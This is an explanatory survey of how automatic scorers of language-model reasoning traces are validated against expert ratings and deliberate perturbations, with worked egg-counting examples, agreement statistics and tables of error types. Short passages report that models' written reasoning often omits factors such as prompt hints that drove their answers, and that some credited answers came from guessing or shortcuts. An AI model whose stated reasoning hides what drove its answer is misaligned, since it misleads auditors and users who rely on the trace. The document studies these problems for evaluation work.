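# How automatic evaluators of language-model reasoning are validated with expert ratings and perturbations

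## What is validated, and against what

Large language models are programs that generate text, and since about 2022 people have routinely had them work through hard questions in writing before answering. These written steps are called a reasoning trace, or "chain of thought" in much of the literature. People read traces to check an answer or to find where a solution went wrong, and developers use them to train further models. There are far too many traces for people to grade, so researchers have built automatic evaluators, or metrics, that give a score or a label to a trace or to one of its steps. An evaluator can be wrong, so researchers validate it by checking whether its scores track the quality that its makers intend to measure.

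### Why the final answer is not enough

The cheapest way to grade a trace is to ignore it and compare the final answer with a key. Take this question: Ana has three trays of 12 eggs and 7 loose eggs, and a box holds 10 eggs. How many boxes does she need? Suppose a model writes:

1. Three trays of 12 eggs make 3 × 12 = 38 eggs.
2. With the 7 loose eggs, that is 38 + 7 = 45 eggs.
3. A box holds 10 eggs, so 45 eggs need 5 boxes.

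Step 1 is wrong because the product is 36. The correct total is 43 eggs, which also need five boxes after rounding up, so the trace gets full marks despite the mistake. With 3 loose eggs instead of 7, the same mistake would give 41 eggs and five boxes, but the correct total of 39 needs only four, so the trace would score zero. The reasoning is equally bad in both cases. Answer accuracy can also give too little credit. A trace that correctly reaches 43 and then miscounts the boxes gets the same zero as gibberish.

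In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted real cases of this kind into six patterns. In one, the error doesn't affect the answer. For example, a solver finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for |x|. In another, a bad method happens to give the right number, as when a solver cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4.

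Solutions with a correct final answer contain wrong steps much more often when the problems are harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the earliest wrong step in solutions by twelve open models. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level set.

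Newer models have the same problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) estimated that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited to each frontier model came from guessing, numerical search or a similar shortcut instead of the required derivation. These estimates came from an automatic judge that agreed with blinded PhD experts on about three quarters of a test sample. The judge flagged slightly fewer solutions than the experts did (32.4% against 35.2%), so the estimates are rough and, if anything, a little low.

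*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses engineering problems for which a program computes every intermediate value. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.987 and 0.988 on final answers, but a program that recomputed the displayed arithmetic flagged a wrong calculation in 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude Sonnet 5 showed more calculations per response (5.3 against 3.3), which gave it more chances to make an error, though hardly enough to explain the gap. Across all the models, a domain expert reached a decision on 189 flags and confirmed 171 of them.

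### Kinds of evaluator

Evaluators that score the steps themselves come in four main kinds.

Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a suite of metrics for reasoning traces, matches each step with the closest sentence of the problem. It then rescales the cosine *c* of the angle between the two vectors to (1 + *c*)/2 and averages over the steps.

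An entailment model is a classifier that takes a pair of sentences and returns the probabilities that one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. ROSCOE also includes scores based on such a model. Each is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction between any two steps, or between any step and the problem, so a single contradiction lowers the score of the whole trace.

Developers train a process reward model to score each step of a solution, given the problem and the earlier steps. The training labels come from human annotators, automatic procedures or both (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*). One automatic procedure has a model complete the solution many times from a given step and labels that step with the share of completions that reach the correct answer.

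An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as the evaluator. Depending on the prompt, it judges the whole trace, locates the first wrong step, or grades one step at a time.

### Four criteria

"Good reasoning" covers several things, and researchers use inconsistent names for them. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, reduced the terms to four criteria. The egg problem can illustrate a failure to meet each one.

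*Groundedness* measures whether a step is true to the query, meaning the question and any accompanying documents. The step "Ana has four trays of 12 eggs" fails because she has three trays in the question.

A step has *validity* if it contains no error of inference. In factual tasks, this usually means that earlier steps entail the new one, or at least do not contradict it. In mathematics, it means that the calculation is correct, so a step stating "3 × 12 = 38" is invalid.

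A step is *coherent* if earlier steps supply what it needs. If a trace goes straight from "3 × 12 = 36" to "43 eggs need five boxes", the second step is incoherent because no earlier step derives the 43. It is still valid, since 43 can be derived from the question. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste, and Lee and Hockenmaier regard coherence as more subjective than the other criteria.

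A step has *utility* if it helps to reach the correct answer. "43 is a prime number" is true but does not help to find the number of boxes. Some researchers measure utility by comparing the step with a known solution. Others estimate the probability of reaching the correct final answer from that step.

An evaluator can do well on one criterion and badly on another because the criteria call for different information. For example, the step "3 × 12 = 38" is invalid, but a model that continues from 38 will very likely compute 45 and then five boxes, so the probability of a correct answer hardly falls. A process reward model trained on such probabilities would probably score the step highly. It could therefore predict success very well and still be useless for finding wrong sums. An entailment model can miss a different kind of error because it processes sentences in pairs, and nothing in a pair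 shows that an addition is missing from the trace. In the benchmark results that Lee and Hockenmaier collected, skill carried over well between some criteria and poorly between others.

The choice of test material also limits what a validation can show. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) found that in *GRACE*, a benchmark of reasoning over supplied passages, at least 97% of the errors in two sets of multi-document questions involved mishandled evidence, while at least 98% of those in two sets of exam-style logic questions were failures of inference. A metric tested only on the logic questions would be tested on almost no grounding errors, so a high score there would be weak evidence that it can judge groundedness.

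### Written reasoning and internal computation

All four criteria concern the text of the trace, not whether it describes how the model actually arrived at its answer. The word "faithfulness" is used for both. Pham and colleagues distinguish context faithfulness, where the source supports each step, from process faithfulness, where the trace reflects the model's internal decision process. A step can have either without the other. The name of ROSCOE's "Faithfulness" score adds to the confusion, because the score measures similarity to the source text.

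There are good reasons to doubt process faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that traces tend to leave out factors that influenced the answer, because a model's internal computation runs along many parallel paths while a trace is a single sequence of sentences. It cites an experiment by Chua and Evans that put hints in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, mentioned the hints 59% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did so only 7% of the time.

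Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how single reasoning steps affect the final answer. They cut a trace off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. In one trace, two self-checking steps read almost alike, but one left this rate unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. LLM judges given only the text identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score that noise in the measurements would allow. The traces came from fairly small models (at most 8 billion parameters) working on mathematics.

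*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) replies that such findings do not justify rejecting written reasoning altogether, since measured faithfulness can be substantially higher under other criteria or with more samples. This kind of validation does not have to settle that dispute. Expert raters read the text and perturbations alter it, so both test the quality of the written reasoning and neither gives access to the computation behind it. A trace can be a flawless proof and still misrepresent how the model found the answer. That is harmless to a student who wants the proof, but an auditor who wants to know what drove the model's answer cannot learn it from a quality score, even a well-validated one.

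### The two standards

Researchers validate an evaluator by comparing its scores with expert judgement and with deliberate damage to the reasoning. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a metric named MarODE and calls agreement with experts "soundness" and sensitivity to damage "goodness". Golovneva and colleagues had already used both standards for ROSCOE, with "human judged" datasets for agreement with experts and "diagnostics" datasets for sensitivity to damage. ROSCOE and MarODE are useful main cases because there are published results for each on both standards.

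People competent in the subject rate a set of traces for soundness, and the metric does well if it ranks the traces as they do. The great strength of this method is that the traces contain natural errors, which a model made without being asked to. But an error that is rare in the sample goes almost untested, however serious it is. Experts also overlook mistakes. And a metric can agree with them for the wrong reason, by tracking something that merely accompanies quality, such as length or polish. This danger is real in related work, where *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of paired comparisons, with predictors that used only the surface form of the text.

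Experimenters test goodness by perturbing a trace, which means changing it to make its reasoning worse, for instance by repeating a step or altering a number. They know what they changed, so nobody has to look for the error, and they can produce thousands of examples with little effort. ROSCOE's diagnostic labels record only whether a trace is perturbed. The MarODE experiments graded the damage by applying up to six perturbations per trace and lowering the target score by 0.1 for each.

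This standard can miss any error that its designers did not think of. Artificial errors may also leave marks that natural ones lack. For example, a program can detect a duplicated sentence without analysing the argument. Some changes, such as swapping two independent steps, do no damage. Nandi and colleagues themselves warn that a high correlation may reflect sensitivity to one particular set of perturbations. Success on this standard also does not establish agreement with experts. Golovneva and colleagues found that their metrics' correlations with human judgement were mostly moderate compared with those on synthetic errors.

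### Reliability and validity

An instrument is reliable if repeated measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. (Validity here is a property of the evaluator, unlike the criterion of the same name, which applies to a reasoning step.) Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly reliable but not valid.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) borrows a list of types of validity evidence from measurement theory. Two of them fit the standards above fairly well. Convergent validity means that scores correlate with other measurements of the same quality, such as expert ratings. Hypothesis validity means that scores agree with what people already know about the quality, for instance that breaking a step in a trace makes it worse.

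Evaluators can agree with one another and still all be invalid. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an attempt to count the falsehoods that agents asserted while working together. The scoring rule counted any statement incompatible with the truth, so it also counted an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when they applied this rule. Their agreement was not evidence of validity, because the error came from the question they were asked.

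Chen and colleagues turn the distinction into two numbers. Let J(x) be a judge's verdict on an item x, and let T be an edit to it:

- Invariance, S, is the probability that J(Tx) = J(x) when the edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged.
- Sensitivity, R, is the probability that J(Tx) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the correct verdict.

A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both are useless, yet each averages 0.5, so S and R have to be reported separately. Across seven LLM judges, with S held at 0.90 or above, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The verdicts almost always stayed the same after harmless edits, but changed after only about a third of the edits that should have changed them. The task was to spot scientific claims that overreach their evidence, so the figures do not transfer directly to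 reasoning traces, but the test design does. A perturbation test needs harmless edits as well as damaging ones to distinguish a metric that responds to damage from one that responds to any change.

### The order of work

Researchers validating a metric first decide what criterion it should measure and whether it should score single steps or whole traces, because the expert ratings and the perturbations both depend on these choices. They then collect expert ratings of traces with natural errors and check how far the experts agree with one another. They also perturb traces and have people confirm that the perturbed traces are worse and that the control edits are harmless. Next they choose a statistic for how closely the metric's ordering matches these labels, and check whether something else, such as trace length, could explain a high value. If the metric's design or training used the same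 kinds of perturbation as the test, they also need to test it on new kinds. Finally, they decide what the scores may be used for, since a metric good enough to compare two models on average may still be too weak to pass or fail a single trace, or to serve as a reward in training.

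## Collecting expert ratings that can serve as a standard

Before collecting expert ratings, researchers must decide which reasoning traces to show, whom to ask, what to ask, how many raters to assign to each trace, and how to handle disagreements. These decisions limit what researchers can conclude from a metric's agreement with the ratings. Published validations differ considerably on all of these choices, and some omit details that readers need to trust the ratings.

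### What the raters record

A rater can judge a trace as a whole or step by step. Whole-trace ratings are quicker and suit a metric that gives one score per trace. Step labels take longer, but they record where the reasoning failed, so they can also test a metric that scores steps. The expert annotators for ProcessBench marked only the earliest wrong step, so they never had to decide whether later steps that built on it were also mistakes.

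Experts can score reasoning traces on a quality scale or label specific errors in them. Scores from 1 to 5 rank the traces, but two raters may both give a 3 for unrelated reasons. A yes-or-no answer about one kind of error is easier to check and dispute, but it doesn't record how much the error matters.

For ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues collected all of these. Their interface displayed the problem and the trace, with each sentence of the trace treated as a step. An expert gave the whole trace one score from 1 to 5 for overall quality, from "incomprehensible and wrong" to "clear and correct", and another for whether it made sense, even if it failed to address the problem. The expert then answered nine yes-or-no questions about errors: bad grammar, contradiction of the problem, faulty deduction, invented information, redundant information, repetition, ignorance of general knowledge, wrong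 arithmetic and missing steps. The researchers drew these categories from their own reading of model-written explanations, so the categories reflect the errors that language models tended to make in 2022.

The instructions required experts to check the arithmetic in each step in isolation and ignore errors carried over from earlier steps. In the egg problem, they would flag "3 × 12 = 38" but pass "38 + 7 = 45". Without this rule, two careful raters could easily count different numbers of errors in the same trace.

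For MarODE, Nandi and colleagues collected only scale ratings. Their experts answered six questions about each trace, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The questions cover five topics (logical progression, clarity, grounding in the evidence, whether the verdict follows, and overall quality) because the second and third questions on the printed form are identical questions about clarity. The accompanying text lists absence of redundancy among the rated qualities, and the last question on the form mentions "novelty", so Nandi and colleagues presumably meant the third question to cover repetition. The duplicate may be only an error in the published figure, which would not affect the ratings. But if the experts filled in the form as printed, they rated clarity twice and never rated redundancy, which MarODE penalises.

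Nandi and colleagues also do not explain how they got from the six answers to the single rating they compared with the metric. This matters because averaging all six would count clarity twice, while using only the overall question would not.

A third option is a single yes-or-no label based on written rules. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeRQ-Bench, a benchmark that labels each trace of a model's reasoning about computer code as correct or incorrect. Two of its four datasets take their labels from earlier work. For each of the other two, experts applied 13 written rules. For example, when a model summarises code, its reasoning must not attribute functions to the code that it does not have. When a model looks for bugs, its reasoning must acknowledge every bug that affects observable behaviour. A yes-or-no label carries less information than a score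 from 1 to 5, and a trivial slip can count the same as a disastrous one, but another team could apply the same rules and check the result.

### Who counts as an expert

Golovneva and colleagues found it hard to get accurate annotations from anonymous crowd workers, even at average pay of more than $30 an hour, and relied on five experts instead. The experts took an average of 754 seconds for a session of at most five traces, or slightly over two and a half minutes per trace. At that pace, one pass through all 965 traces takes about 40 hours. The traces were short (one published example has five sentences), and a current model's reasoning can run to many pages, so rating the same number of traces would now take far longer.

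Raters often need specific knowledge as well as patience. In one CodeRQ-Bench trace, the plan for a function that resets Python's logging system calls `logging.shutdown()` in an early step. This is wrong because, according to Python's documentation, that call is only for when a program exits. But the plan is orderly and looks plausible, and two automatic evaluators gave it 3 out of 3 and 4 out of 5. A programmer who neither knew about the restriction nor looked it up would probably pass the trace too, so access to reference material can matter as much as general competence.

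This literature uses the word "expert" loosely. Descriptions of the annotation for ROSCOE, MarODE and CodeRQ-Bench use it without giving anyone's qualifications, whereas ProcessBench specified doctoral-level training in mathematics. Researchers can also test the raters. For *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test in mathematics and English reading. The students judged whether models' answers to competition problems were correct, sometimes seeing the model's reasoning and sometimes not.

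This question has a known answer, so the researchers could score the raters themselves. It does not measure reasoning quality, though, since a bad trace with a lucky answer would count as correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the reasoning. Each student judged eight items in each condition, which makes 127 and 123 correct judgements out of 152. A gap of four judgements is too small to show that the reasoning misled anyone. Still, screened raters were wrong about one time in six on a simpler question than how good the reasoning was, and reading the trace did not make them more accurate. Anyone collecting quality ratings could check their raters the same way by including a few traces with known errors.

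### How many raters, and what to do when they disagree

With only one rater per trace, nobody can separate the rater's slips from the quality of the trace. Several raters make the slips visible, provided that they work independently at first. For three or more people choosing among categories, a common measure of their agreement is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of rating pairs for the same trace that agree, and P_e is the share expected to agree if the raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. The statistic is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

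The three experts for CodeRQ-Bench drew up guidelines together and then labelled every trace independently. Li and colleagues computed kappa before any discussion. The experts then discussed the traces they had disagreed on and settled on a consensus label for each. Where a disagreement exposed an ambiguous rule, they rewrote the rule and relabelled the affected traces.

Kappa was 0.91 for the 139 traces about summarising code and 0.95 for the 252 about finding bugs. The experts settled 4.32% and 3.57% of the labels by discussion, or six and nine traces. The kappa for code summarisation can be reproduced from the counts. When three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the observed agreement is P_o = 1 − (6/139) × (2/3) ≈ 0.971. The final labels were 112 correct and 27 incorrect, so the agreement expected by chance is P_e ≈ (112/139)² + (27/139)² ≈ 0.687. Kappa is then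 (0.971 − 0.687) / (1 − 0.687) ≈ 0.91. Correcting for chance matters because most of the labels are "correct", and raters who usually choose the same label will often agree by accident.

It also matters that the experts labeled independently before discussing their labels. Independent labels show whether the guidelines lead different people to the same verdict, and the later discussion corrects careless mistakes. If the experts had conferred from the start, a confident one could have swayed the others, and a high kappa would have been weak evidence that the guidelines produce consistent verdicts. Even with independent labels, kappa is evidence only of reliability, because three people who write their guidelines together can all overlook the same problem.

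In describing their annotation, Golovneva and colleagues do not say how many experts rated each trace or how often the experts agreed. Nandi and colleagues had three experts but do not report whether all three rated every trace or how closely their scores matched. Without this information, readers cannot tell how much of a weak correlation between a metric and the ratings is due to the metric and how much is due to noise in the ratings.

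A better design measures how well the experts agree with each other and with the evaluator on the same traces. Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026) did this in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* for an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, that scored mathematical reasoning from 1 to 5. Four experts separately scored 100 traces using the judge's rubric. The researchers then computed Spearman correlations between the judge and each expert, and between the experts. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. The judge's correlations with the experts ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 and averaged 0.74, which Mei and colleagues describe as comparable to the agreement among the experts.

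A figure of 0.74 is hard to interpret without that comparison, which suggests that the judge agreed with the experts about as well as a fifth expert would have. If the researchers had hired only one of the four experts, they could have reported a figure as low as 0.65 or as high as 0.83 for the same judge and traces.

The experts and the judge used the same rubric, which covers eight qualities, including repetition, verbosity, clarity and rigour. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the judge applies the rubric as people do, but much weaker evidence that the rubric describes good reasoning. Without the rubric, the experts might have penalised a logical gap far more heavily than a repeated step.

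### When more than one rating is defensible

Raters sometimes disagree because a question has more than one reasonable answer, but consensus procedures treat disagreement as a mistake to remove. In one CodeRQ-Bench task, a model had to write a function that sets options in the programming language R, without being told which options. The model's reasoning picked some common ones and wrote them into the function without mentioning that the task was underspecified. The trace is labeled "incorrect" for that reason. The label is fair, but a programmer who expects colleagues to fill such gaps with sensible defaults could defend the label "correct". Discussion among raters would produce a single label without settling the question.

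Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) named this problem rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It occurs when the criteria allow several reasonable readings, so that a rater could regard more than one rating as correct. Most rating forms make the rater pick one option, even when two seem equally good. A form can instead let the rater mark every option they could defend. Guerdan and colleagues call the marked options a response set.

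Forcing experts to choose between two answers can make the worse automatic judge score higher. Suppose experts decide whether each of 100 traces is missing a step. The answer is clear in 60 traces. In the other 40 the experts could defend either answer, but they always say that nothing is missing when they have to choose. Judge A gets 50 of the 60 clear cases right and says "nothing missing" in all 40 open ones, so it agrees with the experts on 90 traces. Judge B gets all 60 clear cases right but says "step missing" in the open ones, so it agrees with them on only 60.

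| | Matches the experts' forced choice | Gives an answer the experts could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Judge B | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Someone who selects a judge by the experts' forced choices would pick A, which makes ten real mistakes, over B, which makes none. B scores lower only because it chooses differently from the experts in cases where they have no firm view.

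The example is invented and extreme, but Guerdan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with real judges. Validation against forced choices can select a worse judge than validation against response sets. They tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity (whether a text is offensive or harmful). In reasoning traces, the problem is probably smaller for arithmetic, where a sum is either right or wrong. It could be just as serious for coherence, which depends on how much a writer may leave out. The experts for ROSCOE, MarODE and CodeRQ-Bench and the four who worked with Mei and colleagues all gave forced choices, so nobody can now tell their firm verdicts from their leanings.

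### Which traces to rate

Golovneva and colleagues took their traces from five datasets: DROP (questions about a passage that require counting or sums), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), and CosmosQA and SemEval (common sense about everyday stories). The language model GPT-3 wrote all the traces except those for GSM8K, which came from earlier work. The table gives the number of traces in which the experts found each error. One trace can appear in several rows.

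| Error | DROP (210 traces) | GSM8K (200) | e-SNLI (151) | CosmosQA (195) | SemEval (209) | All (965) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 109 | 81 | 40 | 99 | 67 | 396 |
| Factuality | 19 | 56 | 15 | 44 | 31 | 165 |
| Coherency | 20 | 57 | 17 | 48 | 17 | 159 |
| Redundancy | 25 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 86 |
| Commonsense | 3 | 58 | 5 | 18 | 1 | 85 |
| Grammar | 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 31 |
| Hallucination | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 27 |
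| Repetition | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Missing steps appeared in 41% of the traces, but repetition and wrong arithmetic each appeared in only about 1%. In 23 of the 45 combinations of error type and dataset, fewer than ten traces have the error, and in three none do. Only two DROP traces contain wrong arithmetic, so any correlation between a metric and arithmetic errors in that dataset depends on how the metric scored those two. Even in GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, only 7 traces contain wrong arithmetic, while 58 contain a commonsense error, a category that includes not knowing how to compute a quantity. Checking arithmetic perfectly would therefore add almost nothing to a metric's measured agreement with the ratings. The counts may well reflect how often these models made each error, but they make the ratings a poor test of whether a metric detects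 the rarer ones.

MarODE's sample may have a more basic weakness, because the experts probably rated reference solutions rather than model-generated reasoning. The sample consists of 600 traces, 150 each from GSM8K, EntailmentBank (chains of scientific facts), ProofWriter (deductions from stated rules) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need unstated intermediate steps). Nandi and colleagues don't say outright that these are reference solutions, but they describe them as "high-quality reference data" and contrast them with model-generated traces, and all four benchmarks come with reference reasoning.

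If they did, most of the traces deserved high marks. The ranking would then depend on small differences between good solutions, which experts are least likely to agree on. The sample would also contain few of the errors that models make, which are the main reason to consult experts in addition to perturbing traces. MarODE's perturbation tests do include model-written traces, but these concern political claims. The two standards therefore cover different material, and the metric could succeed on both without agreeing with experts about model-written reasoning.

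Filtering by final answer also narrows the range of quality among the traces. All 100 traces that the experts scored for Mei and colleagues had correct answers. This suited their aim of telling good solutions from poor ones among those that reach the right answer, and it kept raters from simply rewarding a correct result. But it also removes many of the worst failures. In a larger sample filtered the same way, the judge's average score was 4.57 out of 5 for whether the answer follows from the reasoning and 2.99 for clarity. When nearly every trace does well on a quality, the ratings are of little use for testing whether an evaluator detects its absence.

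A validation sample needs enough traces of both correct and incorrect reasoning, because a metric has to separate the two groups. A large random sample does not guarantee this. Li and colleagues removed easy material (functions of fewer than five lines and programs with nothing worse than syntax errors). They then sampled 139 of 282 functions and 252 of 3,492 programs, enough to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points at 90% confidence. Those sample sizes are suitable for estimating how often the model reasons correctly, but the size of the smaller group matters more for validation. Only 27 of the 139 traces about summarising code contain incorrect reasoning. One of the datasets with older labels has the opposite imbalance, with 21 correct traces out of 111.

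Researchers can correct such imbalances by choosing cases deliberately. Zhu and colleagues selected 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers so that a language model had judged half of each set correctly at a glance and the other half incorrectly. This guaranteed plenty of hard cases but made the averages unrepresentative. Across three models, quick verdicts were right only 55% of the time on these items, but the selection had built in a figure near one half. A deliberately chosen sample is therefore useful for testing whether an evaluator catches a certain error, but a random sample is still needed to estimate how the evaluator performs on ordinary traces.

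Enrichment also requires finding the rare errors first. In ROSCOE's GSM8K sample, 7 of 200 traces contain wrong arithmetic. At that rate, experts would have to read about 1,400 traces to collect 50 with wrong arithmetic, which would take roughly 60 hours at the pace of ROSCOE's raters.

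## Making perturbations and checking that they do the intended damage

Perturbation avoids the long search for rare errors, because a program can put a wrong sum into each of 50 correct traces almost instantly. But researchers have to check that their edits damage the reasoning and leave no other sign of tampering that a metric could detect.

### ROSCOE's twelve rules

Take a correct solution to the egg problem:

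1. The three trays hold 3 × 12 = 36 eggs.
2. Ana has 7 loose eggs.
3. That makes 36 + 7 = 43 eggs.
4. A box holds 10 eggs, so she needs 5 boxes.

For ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues devised 12 rules for damaging such solutions. They applied them to half of the reference solutions in six datasets, using the last four rules only for mathematics. The table shows how each rule could change the egg solution.

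| Rule | Intended error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a step | Repetition | Step 3 appears twice |
| Remove a step | Missing step | Step 1 disappears, so nothing explains the 36 |
| Shuffle steps | Incoherence | The order becomes 4, 1, 3, 2 |
| Swap a step | Incoherence | Steps 3 and 4 change places |
| Negate a step | Factuality | "Ana does not have 7 loose eggs." |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | A new last step: "The ticket costs $8." |
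| Grammar error | Grammar | "The three trays 3 × 12 = 36 eggs." |
| Semantic change | Factuality | "Ben has 7 loose eggs." |
| Shuffle numbers | Arithmetic, common sense or factuality | "The three trays hold 7 × 36 = 10 eggs," and so on |
| Shuffle operations | As above | "3 + 12 = 36" and "36 × 7 = 43" |
| Random number | As above | "3 × 12 = 58" |
| Random operation | As above | "36 − 7 = 43" |

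A trace is counted as perturbed even if the edit didn't make its reasoning worse. For example, steps 1 and 2 of the egg solution don't depend on each other, so swapping them does no damage. The solution has three pairs of neighbouring steps, so a program that swapped one pair at random would do no damage at least a third of the time. Golovneva and colleagues had a similar problem with ProofWriter, where a solution can list facts and rules in various orders and still be correct. They say this is why their metrics had lower correlations on that dataset.

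Other perturbations introduce errors that models rarely make. The hallucination rule inserts a step from an unrelated problem, and a metric based on embedding similarity can flag that step just because the topic changes, as when a sentence about tickets appears in a solution about eggs. Models' own hallucinations tend to stay on topic. In an example from Golovneva and colleagues, a model has to add up the meat that five basketball players ate, and it says that two players who ordered vegetarian meals ate "a total of 2 ounces of meat".

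Changing a number leaves a subtler clue, because later steps still use the original number. If the program turns 36 into 58 in step 1, step 3 still reads "36 + 7 = 43". A model that had arrived at 58 itself would normally have written "58 + 7 = 65". An evaluator can therefore catch the planted error by comparing steps 1 and 3, without doing the multiplication. It would then miss the same mistake when a model makes it naturally, because the later steps would agree with the wrong number.

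### MarODE's fourteen operators

Nandi and colleagues sort their operators by scope. Ten are local and change particular steps, three are global and affect the structure of the whole trace, and one changes the surface of the text.

| Operator | Scope | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate ambiguity | Local | Makes the second-to-last step ambiguous |
| Temporal confusion | Local | Alters or misorders references to time |
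| Irrelevant elaboration | Local | Adds fluent material that is beside the point |
| Duplication | Local | Repeats steps word for word |
| Underspecification | Local | Removes details that the explanation needs |
| Antonym insertion | Local | Puts opposites into key claims |
| Definitional redundancy | Local | Repeats definitions |
| Modal logic confusion | Local | Confuses what is possible, necessary or certain |
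| Quantifier abuse | Local | Distorts claims about "all" or "some" |
| Key concept swap | Local | Replaces central people, things or ideas |
| Unsupported conclusion | Global | Adds a conclusion that earlier steps do not support |
| Ordering | Global | Reorders the steps |
| Final verdict insertion | Global | Announces a verdict too early |
| Random hyphenation | Surface | Inserts stray hyphens |

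Nandi and colleagues call these operators "human-centric", and many are named after things people do when they argue badly, but the damage is automated. Each operator is a function that takes the steps of a trace and returns altered ones, and the operators are drawn at random. The test draws on a collection of 129,000 traces (five models wrote three each for 8,600 political claims), far too many to edit by hand.

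Nandi and colleagues' description of the operators does not say whether they follow fixed rules or call a language model, though the code is public. The difference matters for an operator like irrelevant elaboration, because a rule would probably insert a stock sentence unrelated to the claim, which is easy to detect by topic, whereas a language model could write a digression that fits the topic. They also do not report checking whether people find the edited traces worse than the originals.

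### Rules, language models and people

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, made perturbations from the same 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning in two ways, with fixed rules and with a language model. They needed many false steps to test systems that translate reasoning steps into the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, because a good translation of a false step should also be false.

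The rule-based program first tries to change the last number in a step and to swap an arithmetic or comparison sign. If it can do neither, it adds or removes a "not", and as a last resort it puts "It is false that" in front of the sentence. It needs almost no compute, and anyone with the same random seed gets the same edits. But it edits characters without regard to meaning, so it can turn "17 is odd" into "13 is odd", which is still true.

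For the main benchmark, Cornish and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite each step instead. They told it to make the smallest change that makes the step false, and to choose an error that could pass for a model's hallucination or a student's misconception. This should give more realistic errors but somewhat less control, because a language model may change something it wasn't told to change.

Most of their results changed little when rules instead of a model made the errors. The shares of each outcome moved by 2.5 percentage points on average, and the four specialised translation systems kept the same ranking. But for one system, Goedel, the share of altered steps whose translation could be proved true rose by 9 to 11 points on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that Goedel detects and silently corrects formulaic errors more easily. The rise could also come partly or wholly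 from more of the rule-made steps still being true, since a faithful translation of a true step would be provable too.

Edits by a language model can also leave clues, particularly if the model rewrites only one step. In a dataset that Tutek and colleagues built this way, one trace explains why sandals are a poor choice in snow. The edited step says that snow is warm and sticky, but the next still says that sandals in snow make your feet "cold and wet". To avoid this, a model could rewrite every step after the altered one, but it might then correct the introduced error.

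Writing perturbations by hand is the slowest and most expensive method, but people can judge whether a change matters as they make it. Gardner and colleagues popularised hand-made edits in 2020 with "contrast sets", in which people who know a dataset well, often its creators, make small changes to test items that usually alter the right answer. A later set, BUMP (2023), contains 889 news summaries, each with a single factual error written by a person. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports that BUMP's creators relied on people because errors written by models differed systematically from those written by humans. That finding concerns summaries, and models have improved a great deal since 2023, but it is still a reason to compare model-written errors with human ones before assuming that they are realistic.

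### Labels for the amount of damage

ROSCOE's main labels are binary, but in a smaller test on two datasets, Golovneva and colleagues planted one, two or three errors per trace and used the number as the label. Nandi and colleagues built their whole perturbation test on counts of this kind. They assign each trace a target *p* from 0 to 6 and apply randomly drawn operators, none of them twice, until *p* have succeeded. The label is

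s(p) = 1 − 0.1p

so an untouched trace gets 1.0 and a trace with six edits gets 0.4. "Success" seems to mean only that the operator found something to change. Quantifier abuse, for example, needs a claim about "all" or "some" to distort.

The label therefore measures the number of edits, not their severity. A trace whose only flaw is a stray hyphen gets 0.9, and so does a trace whose only flaw is an unsupported conclusion. If the first trace also repeats a definition, its label drops to 0.8, below that of the second trace. A metric that sensibly ranks the trace with the unsupported conclusion lower is then penalized for disagreeing with the labels.

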